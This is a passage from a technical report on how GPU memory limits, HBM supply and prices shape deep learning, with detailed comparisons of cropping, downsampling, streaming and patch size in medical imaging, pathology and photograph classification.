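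Memory makers describe bandwidth as the bigger problem. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, said that computing speed triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, 2026). Micron sells HBM, so it gains if customers think they need more of it. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed did triple every two years, but bandwidth grew about 2.4 times over the same interval. 16-bit speed only doubled, so bandwidth grew faster.

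Memory capacity and bandwidth also don't always rise together. The TPU 8t has 12.5 percent more capacity than Ironwood but 11.5 percent less bandwidth, apparently because Google chose slower memory to cut costs. Nvidia originally listed Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB per second, the figure Wccftech reproduced, but now lists it as 19.2 TB per second.

### Why HBM is expensive

Sreeramaneni said that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, for the same capacity (a wafer is the disc of silicon that chips are cut from). The extra area goes to the wiring and power supply that let many parts of the chip work at once. One chip of HBM3E, the previous generation of HBM, delivers 256 GB per second, while one DDR5 chip delivers about 8.

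Sreeramaneni said the gap in wafer area was "definitely not getting better" with newer generations. Micron has a reason to present HBM as inherently costly, since HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. But *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026), by the chip analysis firm TechInsights, gives a similar figure of three to four times as many wafers per bit.

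Memory is now the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The rise is likely but not certain, because if every component's price were at the extreme of its likely range, the share could have been as high as 62 percent at the start or as low as 54 percent at the end. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

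At HBM's late-2025 share of component cost, halving the HBM on a chip would cut that cost by roughly 30 percent. A memory-saving method would not necessarily let a maker build that chip, though, because removing half the stacks would also halve the bandwidth.

### The shortage and how long it may last

HBM supply has limited how many AI chips the industry can make. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor chips. A designer short of processors could outbid phone makers for factory space, but nearly all HBM was already going to AI, so more could only come from new production. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

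The shortage has spread to ordinary memory because all three suppliers have moved production to HBM. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63 percent in the second and 13 to 18 percent in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. Together, these increases brought prices to about three and a half times their level at the end of 2025. In November, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported that tight supply was still pushing up GPU prices.

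Forecasts for the end of the shortage range from late 2027 to after 2030. SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to help before late 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from the think tank CSIS. Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply in 2030 even with new plants. SK Hynix profits from high prices, so its forecast deserves some caution. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* for the research firm Gartner, also expects new capacity to make little difference before 2028. One reason for the delay is that a new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

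### Export controls on HBM

Chinese chip designers also face US export controls that restrict sales of HBM to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. New controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, and Epoch AI still described it as closed in May 2026. The loss of Chinese buyers partly explains why the four US designers' share of HBM rose so sharply in early 2025.

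In the second half of 2026, much of the US debate was about US companies buying Chinese memory chips. Apple has asked for limited permission to use them in consumer products. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, November 2026) weighs the risks for US companies that want such chips. They are ordinary memory, so buying them would not directly increase the supply of HBM.

Memory-saving methods are probably more useful in China than elsewhere, since Chinese builders cannot simply pay more for HBM. China does have a domestic memory maker, CXMT, which supplies Huawei and is the fourth-largest producer of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM.

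### The case that supply will catch up

Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, and that this total is growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. If those chips have the same ratio of memory to bandwidth as the H100, they hold roughly 1.7 million TB, enough for the training state of two million models with 70 billion weights each. Most builders are therefore limited by how much HBM they can get access to, rather than by the world's total supply, much of which is used to run finished models.

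Counting host memory, up to 750 GB per Rubin, also raises the chip's ratio of memory to compute from 72 to 260 GB per 16-bit petaflop, about the same as the second version of the A100 had from HBM alone. Host memory can deliver about 600 GB per second to each GPU, which is 32 times slower than HBM. But the A100 could exchange no more than 64 GB per second with its host, so offloading has become much more practical. For the scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, 750 GB would hold the activations of 87 full-resolution layers.

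Chip shortages tend to end in gluts because high prices lead companies to build plants that open at about the same time. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors had begun to worry about a memory glut. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, expects the risk to come when the new plants start production. Counterpoint Research, in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026), expects DRAM capacity to rise 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, but thinks a gradual fall in prices is unlikely before early 2028.

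A 50 percent rise would still be small compared with the growth in computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a rate that would increase it more than sixfold over two years. Data centres already take roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output, so even if they took all of it in 2028, their supply would only about double. Newer manufacturing will fit more bits on each wafer, but closing the gap would take a threefold improvement in two years, which would be far faster than usual. So either memory per unit of speed will keep falling or growth in sales of computing power will slow. HBM could grow faster than memory as a whole, but only by using wafers that would otherwise make host memory.

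### What this does to the value of saving memory

Newer chips have made recomputing activations more worthwhile for training in 8-bit precision, but not much more so in 16-bit. From the H100 to Rubin, memory capacity grew 3.6-fold and 16-bit speed 4-fold, so the trade-off between computing and memory in 16-bit training is about the same as in 2022. Speed in 8-bit grew 8.8-fold, so the extra computation that checkpointing and reversible networks need is now a smaller sacrifice relative to the memory they save. Builders of large language models benefit most.

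Faster links have helped offloading, but the memory shortage has made it more expensive. A 32 GB kit of desktop memory cost about $392 in August 2026, up from $110 to $140 a year earlier. At those prices, 840 GB rose from around $3,300 to $10,300. Server memory is priced differently but comes from the same factories. Methods that shrink the training state, such as 8-bit running averages, have become more valuable because they save memory wherever that state is stored.

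Larger chips help less with training on scans than their added capacity might imply. A Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, but this allows a crop only about 1.5 times as long on each side. A network that filled an H100 with a crop 300 voxels wide could use one about 460 voxels wide on a Rubin. Doubling the resolution of a whole scan in every direction takes eight times the memory. At the pace of Nvidia's chips since 2020, that increase would take six to ten years, depending on which A100 is the starting point.

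## What cropping and downsampling lose in medical images

A typical CT scan of the liver has 113 million voxels. nnU-Net, the standard program for outlining organs and tumours, trains by default on crops of about 2 million voxels from scans that large. Cropping removes the surrounding anatomy. Developers can also shrink a scan, but that removes fine detail.

### What happens to a lesion a few voxels wide

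Suppose a lesion is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, 100 units brighter than the tissue around it. Downsampling the scan by a factor of four in each direction replaces every block of 64 voxels with its average. If the lesion lines up with one block, it becomes a single voxel that is still 100 units brighter than its neighbours. If its centre falls where eight blocks meet, each block contains only 8 lesion voxels, and the lesion becomes eight voxels that are each 12.5 units brighter than the surrounding tissue.

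Averaging also reduces the noise, to about 2.5 units if the noise is independent from voxel to voxel, so a network could still notice the smudge but could not recover the lesion's outline. A lesion two voxels wide in the same unlucky position adds less than 2 units to each of the eight voxels, which is below the noise.

A crop of 128 voxels a side keeps all 64 lesion voxels at full contrast. With 0.8 mm voxels, the crop is about 10 cm wide, slightly less than the length of a kidney. The network may therefore have to classify a dark spot without enough surrounding tissue to identify the organ, and it cannot compare the left kidney with the right.

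Training takes its crops from random positions, so all the detail in the scan eventually reaches the network. For prediction, the software slides a window of the same size across the scan until every voxel has a label. Each label still depends only on the surroundings inside one window, or on an average of the predictions from a few overlapping windows.

### How nnU-Net sets its crop

nnU-Net sets up a segmentation network for a new dataset without manual tuning. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, describe how it picks the crop:

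1. Resample all the scans to a common voxel size, normally the median in the dataset.
2. Start with a crop as large as the median scan.
3. Estimate how much memory a training step would need from the sizes of the network's activations.
4. If that is too much, shorten the crop along the axis where it is longest relative to the median scan, adjust the network to match, and estimate again.
5. Once the step fits, train on two crops at a time. If the whole scan fitted from the start, use the spare memory for a larger batch.

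The chip's memory therefore determines the crop size. The default budget of about 8 GB gives a crop of around 128 voxels a side for large scans. The table shows how much of a median scan that crop covers.

| Dataset | Median scan (voxels) | Share that a 128 × 128 × 128 crop covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, MRI | 36 × 50 × 35 | All of it |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 138 × 169 × 138 | 65% |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 107 × 512 × 512 | 6.3% |
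| Liver tumour, CT | 432 × 512 × 512 | 1.9% |

When the crop covers less than 12.5 percent of the median scan, nnU-Net also trains a pair of networks. The first learns to draw rough outlines on shrunken scans, made by coarsening the voxels 1 percent at a time until the crop covers more than a quarter of the shrunken scan. The second works on full-resolution crops and receives the rough outlines as an extra input.

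For the liver scans, a crop of 128 voxels a side would need voxels about 2.4 times longer in each direction, so a 5 mm tumour six or seven voxels across would be fewer than three across in the first pass. Isensee and colleagues warn that the shrunken pass can cause errors when the target is very small or is identified by its texture. The program also trains the single full-resolution network and keeps whichever does better on held-back scans. Overall, the single network on full-resolution crops did best, so losing context usually did less harm than the alternatives.

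They also say that with unlimited GPU memory, it would generally be better to train at full resolution on a crop that covers the entire image, but they did not test this.

### What a larger memory budget bought

Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, came closer to a test. They ran one version of nnU-Net with three memory budgets, and its rules set the crop size and batch size for each. The table gives Dice scores in percent, averaged over five training runs that each held back a different fifth of the scans. The hours are for one A100 GPU.

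| Dataset | Labelled scans | 9.1 GB, 12 hours | 22.7 GB, 35 hours | 36.6 GB, 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 489 | 86.79 | 88.17 | 88.67 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 88.77 | 89.41 | 89.68 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 80.75 | 81.60 | 81.19 |
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 83.31 | 83.35 | 83.28 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 91.26 | 91.13 | 91.18 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 91.99 | 91.69 | 91.48 |

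Using four times the memory added 1.9 points on KiTS and 0.9 on AMOS. Scores on KiTS differed by 1 to 2 points between the five runs, but this spread overstates the uncertainty in the gain because some groups of scans are harder for every network. Scores on both datasets rose with each increase in memory, so the gains are probably real.

The other datasets show why extra memory may bring no measurable gain. For ACDC, the middle budget already allowed a crop of 20 × 256 × 224 voxels, about the size of a whole heart scan, so the remaining memory went to a batch of ten. In BraTS, the default crop covers most of the brain, and nearly every method gets a similar score. BTCV has only 30 scans, too few to detect small gains. According to *Progressive Growing of Patch Size*, three teams that trained the default nnU-Net on BTCV got 83.08, 83.37 and 83.56, a wider range than the whole BTCV row in the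 table.

On KiTS, the middle budget enlarged the crop from 128 × 128 × 128 voxels (about 13 × 10 × 10 cm) to 160 × 224 × 192 voxels (about 16 × 17 × 15 cm). A whole kidney fits easily in the larger crop, which may explain the gain. But the largest budget also took more than five times as much computing time as the smallest, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the extra context and the extra computation.

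Another network in the same benchmark suggests that a network's design matters a good deal. MedNeXt, a more elaborate convolutional network, scored 88.25 on KiTS and 89.62 on AMOS, using 17.3 GB of memory and 68 hours. Both scores are within half a point of those from the largest nnU-Net budget, which took the same time and more than twice the memory. MedNeXt's crop on AMOS was only 128 voxels a side. A slower MedNeXt variant took 233 hours and did no better on KiTS, so more computing time does not always help either.

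More memory also does not make up for a poor set-up. Isensee and colleagues ran Auto3DSeg, a rival to nnU-Net, on eight GPUs with crops of 224 × 256 × 256 voxels. It took 247 GPU-hours and scored 87.77 on one fifth of KiTS. nnU-Net scored 87.91 on the same scans in 11 hours on one GPU, with crops of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels.

### Smaller crops that work better

nnU-Net's rule assumes that the largest crop that fits is the best choice throughout training. *Progressive Growing of Patch Size* tests an alternative, in which training starts with the smallest crops the network can process and enlarges them in steps until they reach nnU-Net's default size.

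One version keeps the batch the same size, so the early steps, which use small crops, take less computation. Training took 44 percent of the usual time, and scores across 15 datasets were about the same as with ordinary training. The other version fills the memory with many small crops early on, in one case 1,575 at once. It took 89 percent of the usual time, raised the Dice score by about 1.3 percent on average, and did at least as well as ordinary training on all 15 datasets.

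The biggest gains were on tumours. The score for colon cancer rose from 48.41 to 51.02 and for lung tumours from 70.00 to 72.77, while the datasets with many organs gained less than half a point. The likely reason is that a lesion fills a larger share of a small crop. A lesion of 64 voxels makes up 0.003 percent of a crop 128 voxels wide but 0.2 percent of one 32 voxels wide, so with small crops the network trains on far more lesion voxels for the same amount of arithmetic.

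The study shows that filling memory with the largest possible crop at every training step wastes some of that memory. It does not show that context is useless, because the networks finished training on the largest crops and used them for prediction, and the study did not test crops larger than nnU-Net's default.

The same study also directly compared cropping with downsampling. One schedule enlarged the crop, while the other kept the crop's physical size fixed and increased its resolution, so both gave the network the same number of voxels at each stage.

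| Dataset | Fixed crop | Growing crop | Growing resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tumours | 70.00 | 72.30 | 69.42 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 86.02 | 87.22 | 84.63 |
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 83.37 | 83.05 | 82.93 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 88.62 | 88.10 | 87.98 |

Shrinking scored 2.6 to 2.9 points lower than cropping on tumours, but only 0.1 lower on organs. The team attributes this to balance, since shrinking a crop doesn't change the share of tumour in it. Lost detail could also have contributed. The lung result needs some caution, because five repeat runs of the growing-crop schedule on the same scans had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

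Some downsampling can even help with large organs. On AMOS, nnU-Net's default voxels are 0.71 mm wide within each slice and 2 mm thick. Isensee and colleagues switched to 1 mm cubes, which halved the number of pixels in each slice, yet the score rose slightly, from 89.40 to 89.60. On BTCV, a similar change raised it from 83.35 to 84.01. The cubes allowed crops of 192 mm in every direction, so on AMOS the network gave up some detail for a wider view.

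### Reconstructing a scan from raw measurements

Other networks turn a scanner's raw measurements into an image. Cropping is harder for them because an X-ray passes through the whole object, so each measurement mixes voxels inside the crop with voxels outside it.

Vo and Tachella (2026), in *Efficient Unrolled Networks for Large-Scale 3D Inverse Problems*, avoid this problem by using the finished images available during training. They calculate how much everything outside the crop contributed to the measurements and subtract it, which leaves a smaller problem involving only the crop. For a new scan, the software first estimates the whole volume, one piece at a time, and uses that estimate for the subtraction.

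The experiments used MRI scans of brains and CT scans of walnuts, with training on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Most of the crops were eight slices deep, and among these, wider crops gave better images on both datasets. On the brain scans, the gains began to level off above 128 × 128 pixels. Training on crops of that size took 37 GB and 17 hours, while training on full slices of 218 × 170 pixels took 76 GB and 60 hours. The full slices were better by 0.38 decibels on average, so the crops left about 9 percent more squared error.

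On the walnuts, Vo and Tachella report that the gains did not level off with crops up to 384 × 384 pixels, the largest they tried. Those runs used 45 GB of memory and took about 135 hours. Training on the whole volume, 501 voxels in each direction, ran out of memory. If memory use grows in proportion to crop area, crops covering full slices would need around 76 GB, so a larger GPU could show whether the gains continue. Results on walnuts may also not carry over to patients, and in both experiments the team varied crop depth little beyond comparing single slices with eight.

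### Radiographs and mammograms

Flat X-ray images have far fewer pixels than CT scans, but developers often shrink them much more. A chest radiograph about 35 × 43 cm with 0.14 mm pixels is roughly 2,500 × 3,070 pixels, and a 24 × 30 cm mammogram with 0.07 mm pixels is about 3,430 × 4,290. Many networks take images 224 pixels wide because their developers start from weights pretrained on photographs of that size. The table shows how many pixels some typical findings would span at three image widths.

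| Finding | Typical width | Full size | Image 1,024 pixels wide | Image 224 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 150 mm | 1,070 | 440 | 96 |
| Lung nodule | 8 mm | 57 | 23 | 5 |
| Hairline rib fracture | 0.5 mm | 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Breast mass | 15 mm | 214 | 64 | 14 |
| Breast calcification | 0.3 mm | 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

An enlarged heart is easy to recognise at any of these sizes. A nodule five pixels wide is still visible, but it has lost most of the edge detail that helps doctors judge whether it is cancerous. Fractures and calcifications narrower than a pixel largely disappear, though a cluster of calcifications can be an early sign of breast cancer.

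These sizes show which findings are no longer properly visible to a network, but not whether a network trained at full size would use the extra detail. Testing that requires retraining one network on the same images at several sizes and scoring each finding separately. If the scores were averaged, good results on hearts and large masses could hide a complete failure on calcifications.

Researchers no longer need to shrink these images because of memory limits. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Hascoet and colleagues measured needs 1,928 bytes per pixel, so a full chest radiograph would take about 15 GB and a mammogram 28 GB. All four images of a standard mammography examination would take 113 GB, which fits on one Rubin GPU. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since a full mammogram has about 290 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image.

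Cropping a mammogram keeps the calcifications but prevents the network from comparing one breast with the other. A sensible compromise is to use full-resolution crops together with a shrunken copy of the whole image, similar to nnU-Net's pair of networks. The crop locations should not be chosen from the shrunken copy, though, because it may not show the calcifications.

### Pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanned slide can have more than a billion pixels, and at a common magnification it can be divided into about 10,000 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. At 1,928 bytes per pixel, training ResNet-18 on a single slide would require storing 1.3 TB of activations. The reversible version, which recalculates most activations instead of storing them, would still need about 0.4 TB.

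Shrinking the whole slide is not a real option. Reducing it from 100,000 pixels wide to 1,000 would make each pixel cover several cells. Cropping it into tiles causes a different problem, because the label, such as the type of cancer, usually applies to the whole slide and nobody has marked which tiles show it.

#### Freezing the feature extractor

Most builders therefore work in two stages. First, a pretrained network, the feature extractor, turns each tile into a short list of numbers. Then a small network, the aggregator, combines the lists from all the tiles to predict the slide's label. If each list has 1,024 numbers, the lists for a whole slide take up about 20 MB at 2 bytes per number.

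Freezing the feature extractor saves memory because no gradient has to pass back through it. Training the extractor would require the activations for every tile. With a frozen extractor, the software processes each tile once, saves the resulting features to disk and discards the activations. *CARE* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on whole slides at full resolution as impractical and uses frozen features for that reason.

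Even then, with tens of thousands of tiles per slide, Gong and colleagues could fit only small batches in memory. For the first part of training, they therefore divided 34,277 slides into 285,710 pieces of at most 360 tiles each.

The main drawback is that the extractor never learns the task. It may have been trained on photographs of everyday objects, or on tissue images with no information about the disease in question. Builders also can't easily vary the training data by rotating or recolouring the tiles from step to step, because the extractor has already run. Gong and colleagues alter the saved features slightly instead.

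#### Streaming the whole slide

A convolutional layer's output at any point depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. Streaming uses this to compute the exact gradient for a whole slide while holding the activations of only one tile:

1. Run the early layers on one tile at a time without keeping their activations. Save only the output of the last of these layers, which is small because the network has shrunk the picture several times by then.
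2. Join the saved outputs into one map of the slide. Run the remaining layers on the map as usual, forward and backward, to get the learning signal at the map.
3. Run the early layers on each tile again, this time keeping the activations. Start the backward pass from that tile's part of the signal, add the resulting gradients to a running total, and free the activations.

In effect, this is activation checkpointing across the picture as well as through the layers. The tiles have to overlap so that no neighbourhood is split. Suppose the picture is a row of five pixels, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a layer adds each pair of neighbours and multiplies the sum by a weight of 2. The outputs are 6, 10, 14 and 18. If the prediction is their total, 48, and the right answer is 47, the error is 1, and the weight's gradient is the total of the pair sums, 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 24.

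The row can also be split into two tiles, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 4, 5], that share the middle pixel. The sums of neighboring pixels add up to 3 + 5 = 8 in the first tile and 7 + 9 = 16 in the second, which again makes 24. If the second tile started at 4, the pair 3 and 4 would be missing and the total would be 17.

Streaming does not work for layers that combine information from the whole image, such as batch normalization or attention between distant tiles, so these have to come after the join. Like checkpointing, it adds about a third to the computing time, and somewhat more for the overlaps. Processing every tile at every step adds even more time.

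Tang, Oin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting End-to-End Learning with Slide-level Supervision in Computational Pathology*, group streaming with other methods that train on full slides. They consider these methods computationally demanding and their results unsatisfactory. Their own method competes with streaming, so their opinion is not neutral.

#### Training on a sample of tiles

Tang and colleagues trained the extractor and aggregator together, but on a random sample of tiles from each slide. They used a plain ResNet pretrained on ordinary photographs and their own aggregator, ABMILX.

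Earlier attempts at such end-to-end training had done poorly, and Tang and colleagues blame the aggregators. An aggregator gives each tile a weight, and the learning signal the extractor gets from that tile is proportional to the weight. If the untrained aggregator puts most of the weight on a few irrelevant tiles, the extractor learns mainly from those. Its features get worse, which makes the next weights worse. ABMILX spreads the weight over several independent scores and over tiles that look alike. On a breast cancer task, end-to-end training scored 89.23 with the standard aggregator, ABMIL, and 93.97 with ABMILX. Both runs took 9 hours, so lack of memory did not hold back the standard aggregator.

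The table compares the same ResNet-50, frozen and trained, with the best result from any frozen extractor pretrained on large collections of pathology slides. The grading score is the percentage of prostate slides graded correctly. For cancer subtypes, the score is the chance that the network ranks a random slide of one type above a random slide of the other. For survival, it is the chance that the network correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer, so guessing would score 50.

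| Task | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, trained end to end | Best frozen pathology extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer grading (PANDA) | 61.05 | 78.83 | 78.54 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 87.45 | 95.17 | 94.84 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.28 | 97.06 | 97.81 |
| Survival, lung cancer | 61.25 | 64.72 | 65.55 |
| Survival, breast cancer | 63.79 | 67.20 | 67.95 |
| Survival, bladder cancer | 58.64 | 60.78 | 60.83 |

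Backpropagating into the ResNet improved its results on all six tasks, by nearly 18 points on prostate grading. The trained and frozen versions used tiles at different magnifications, which may account for a little of the gain. A large pathology extractor with frozen weights did about as well as the trained ResNet. The differences on survival prediction are far smaller than their margins of error, which are 8 points or more.

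Training end to end took 22 hours for ResNet-50 on an RTX 3090 consumer GPU, and 9 hours and 9 GB for the smaller ResNet-18. Using GigaPath, one of the large frozen extractors, took 29 hours, including 6 to process the slides. Building GigaPath took 3,072 hours on A100 GPUs. End-to-end training can therefore substitute for building a large extractor and takes far less compute, but it adds little for a lab that can download one.

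More memory would have allowed larger samples, but these did not reliably improve results. On the prostate slides, a sample of 128 tiles gave 78.34 percent and 512 gave 75.62, even though 512 tiles covered nearly everything in an average slide, which has about 505. The best sample was 512 tiles for breast cancer subtype and 768 for survival, and both scored lower at 1,280. Except for the prostate data, the team had only training and test slides, with none set aside for choosing settings such as sample size, so the best scores may be slightly too high.

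Streaming would let the same network train on every tile. The magnification that Tang and colleagues used for breast slides gives around 3,000 tiles. If time grew in proportion to the number of tiles, the 9-hour run on 512 tiles would take about three days at that magnification and about ten days at twice the magnification, with 10,000 tiles. A lab could spend that long on one run, but the sampling results give little reason to expect better accuracy from it.

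In *Dynamic Residual Encoding with Slide-Level Contrastive Learning*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2025) save features for every tile in the dataset. At each training step, they run the extractor on a few sampled tiles, update those tiles' features, and combine them with the saved features of the slide's other tiles. The prediction uses the whole slide, but the gradient comes only from the sampled tiles. The saved features are slightly out of date because the extractor has changed since it produced them.

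### Crops as extra data, and the shortage of labels

Besides saving memory, cropping gives the network more varied training data. By default, nnU-Net trains on 500,000 crops. On BTCV, where each run uses 24 scans, that is over 20,000 crops per scan, most of them in slightly different positions. Training on whole scans would remove that variety, and the network might memorise the 24 inputs. Random sampling of tiles seems to help in a similar way. When Tang and colleagues divided each slide into regions and sampled evenly from them, scores were up to 2 points lower than with random sampling.

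Someone with unlimited memory would therefore probably still crop for part of training. The growing-crop schedule supports this, since it starts with small crops for balance and variety and moves to large crops for context. But variety cannot explain why the larger memory budgets helped on KiTS and AMOS, where the extra memory was used for larger crops.

The shortage of labels is a more serious objection. A specialist has to outline each tumour by hand, slice by slice, and medical datasets often have a few hundred scans or fewer. Isensee and colleagues tested the value of extra labels with a large network called STU-Net. Training it first on TotalSegmentator, a public collection of CT scans with 104 labelled structures, raised its KiTS score from 85.84 to 88.32 with no change in memory, a larger gain than nnU-Net got from four times the memory. Its BTCV score rose from 83.36 to 84.28, while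 extra memory had not improved nnU-Net's score there. On AMOS, the extra labels added only 0.1 points, while extra memory added 0.9.

Getting the extra labels also took a lot of computation, since the first round of training took about four times as long as the 51-hour second round. Large pathology extractors make a similar trade-off, needing very few labels but learning from huge numbers of slides. UNI, for example, learned from 100 million tiles.

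The benefit of more memory also depends on the number of labeled scans. Larger memory budgets helped most on datasets of 360 and 489 scans and gave no gain on BTCV, which has 30. A builder with few labels should probably look for more data before buying a larger GPU, while one with several hundred large scans may benefit from both.

### Where memory is the limit, task by task

For brain and heart scans, the default crop already covers most or all of the image, so there is little to gain from more memory. For large abdominal organs, quadrupling the memory improved results by less than a point, and slightly coarser voxels did no harm. More memory helped more with tumours in large CT scans, adding about 2 points on KiTS, but extra labels or a better network added about as much.

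In brain MRI reconstruction, doubling the memory improved results only slightly. CT reconstruction is the clearest case of memory limiting quality, though the evidence comes from one study of walnuts. In that study, quality was still rising at the largest crop, and the whole volume did not fit in memory.

Radiographs and mammograms fit on current GPUs at full size, so shrinking them mostly saves time, and the resulting networks are likely to miss calcifications and fine fractures. In pathology, which once looked like the hardest case, an extractor trained on a sample of tiles with a consumer GPU can now match the large frozen extractors on most tasks. Streaming removes the memory limit for convolutional networks but takes days of computing.

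## What reduced resolution and fewer frames lose in photographs and video

Labelled photographs are far more plentiful than labelled scans, so they give a cleaner test of whether discarded detail matters. ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image classifiers, has over a million of them. The average image is about 490 × 430 pixels, but most networks train on copies shrunk to 224 × 224, about a quarter as many pixels.

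### Smaller patches on photographs

With the usual 16 × 16 patches, a vision transformer splits a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 tokens. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) shrank the patches in steps down to single pixels, which gives 50,176 tokens.

Attention is very slow at that length, so for the longest sequences the team used Adventurer, a similar network that replaces attention with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The table lists Adventurer's accuracy, the training memory one photograph takes in an ordinary vision transformer, and the time each network needs for one pass through ImageNet on one A100 GPU.

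| Patch size | Tokens | Accuracy | Memory per photograph | Hours per pass, vision transformer | Hours per pass, Adventurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 82.6% | 0.06 GB | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 83.9% | 0.25 GB | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% | 1.0 GB | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% | 4.1 GB | 80 | 27 |
| 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% | 16.1 GB | 968 | 115 |

Accuracy rose at every step, but 1.3 of the 2 points came from the first fourfold increase in tokens. A further 64-fold increase added the other 0.7. The last step quadrupled Adventurer's training time and added 0.1 points.

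The main obstacle here is computing time, not memory. A consumer GPU with 24 GB could hold one photograph at one token per pixel, and the software could add up gradients over a batch. But at that patch size, the 300 passes the team gave its vision transformers would take about 290,000 hours (33 years) on one A100, compared with four and a half days for 16 × 16 patches. From the top of the table to the bottom, memory grows 260-fold and the vision transformer's time about 2,700-fold.

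Two other experiments help explain the gain. In one, Wang and colleagues kept the 16 × 16 patches and interpolated the token grid to 12,544 tokens, which adds computation but no information. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, against 1.9 points with 2 × 2 patches. In the other, they kept the patch size but used 448 × 448 photographs, which retain more of the original pixels. This produced 784 tokens, the same number as 8 × 8 patches on the smaller photographs, but accuracy was 0.4 points higher. The 784 tokens from the larger photographs did as well as 3,136 tokens from the smaller ones. Enlarging photographs beyond their original size reduced accuracy.

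Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of small patches to information that large patches lose, but they may overstate this loss. A 16 × 16 patch in three colours contains 768 numbers, as many as each token in a standard base-size vision transformer, so the first layer could in principle keep all the information. Small patches may help mainly by making it easier for later layers to compare neighbouring pixels.

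Hardware did limit the team's tests on object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object. The photographs were larger, with a short side of up to 800 pixels. Shrinking the patches from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 and then 4 × 4 raised the 100-million-weight network's average precision, a standard score out of 100, from 48.4 to 49.5 and then 50.3. The team stopped at 4 × 4 and does not specify whether memory or speed was the problem. An 800 × 800 picture makes 40,000 tokens with 4 × 4 patches and 160,000 with 2 × 2.

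### A study in which tiny patches did worse

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Scaling Laws*, found that shrinking patches eventually hurt. They trained vision transformers on about 12 million photographs shrunk to 120 × 120, then measured the error on ImageNet using ten labelled examples of each category. For each patch size, they fitted the curve

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

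where E is the error, C is the amount of computing spent on training, and a, b, c and d are fitted numbers. The first term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so c is the error that would remain after unlimited computing. With 6 × 6 patches, the error fell slightly further than with 8 × 8, but only after a very large amount of computing. With 4 × 4 patches, c was higher, so even unlimited training would have given a worse network.

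The network in this test had only 5.1 million weights, about a twentieth as many as the main one in Wang and colleagues' study. Its size probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the smallest Adventurer, with about 12 million weights, improved from 78.5 to 80.4 percent on 128 × 128 photographs when its patches went from 8 × 8 to 4 × 4.

The training settings probably mattered more. Anagnostidis and colleagues chose them in short runs that used about a twenty-fifth of the compute of their longest runs, and they did not lower the learning rate towards the end of training, as is usual. They expect that a proper schedule would change the numbers but not the overall conclusion. Also, c is an extrapolation, and it is least reliable for small patches, because the same amount of compute covers fewer photographs. This is therefore weak evidence that 4 × 4 patches harm a fully trained network.

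A network learns faster at first with large patches because each photograph takes less computing, so it can process more of them in the same time. Anagnostidis and colleagues started with large patches and switched to smaller ones when their fitted curves showed that smaller patches would be more efficient. Their main result was that this reached the same error with up to 60 percent less computing. They estimate that it would cut the training of a base-size vision transformer from about 120 GPU-hours to 48. Enlarging the crop during training saves time on medical scans for much the same reason.

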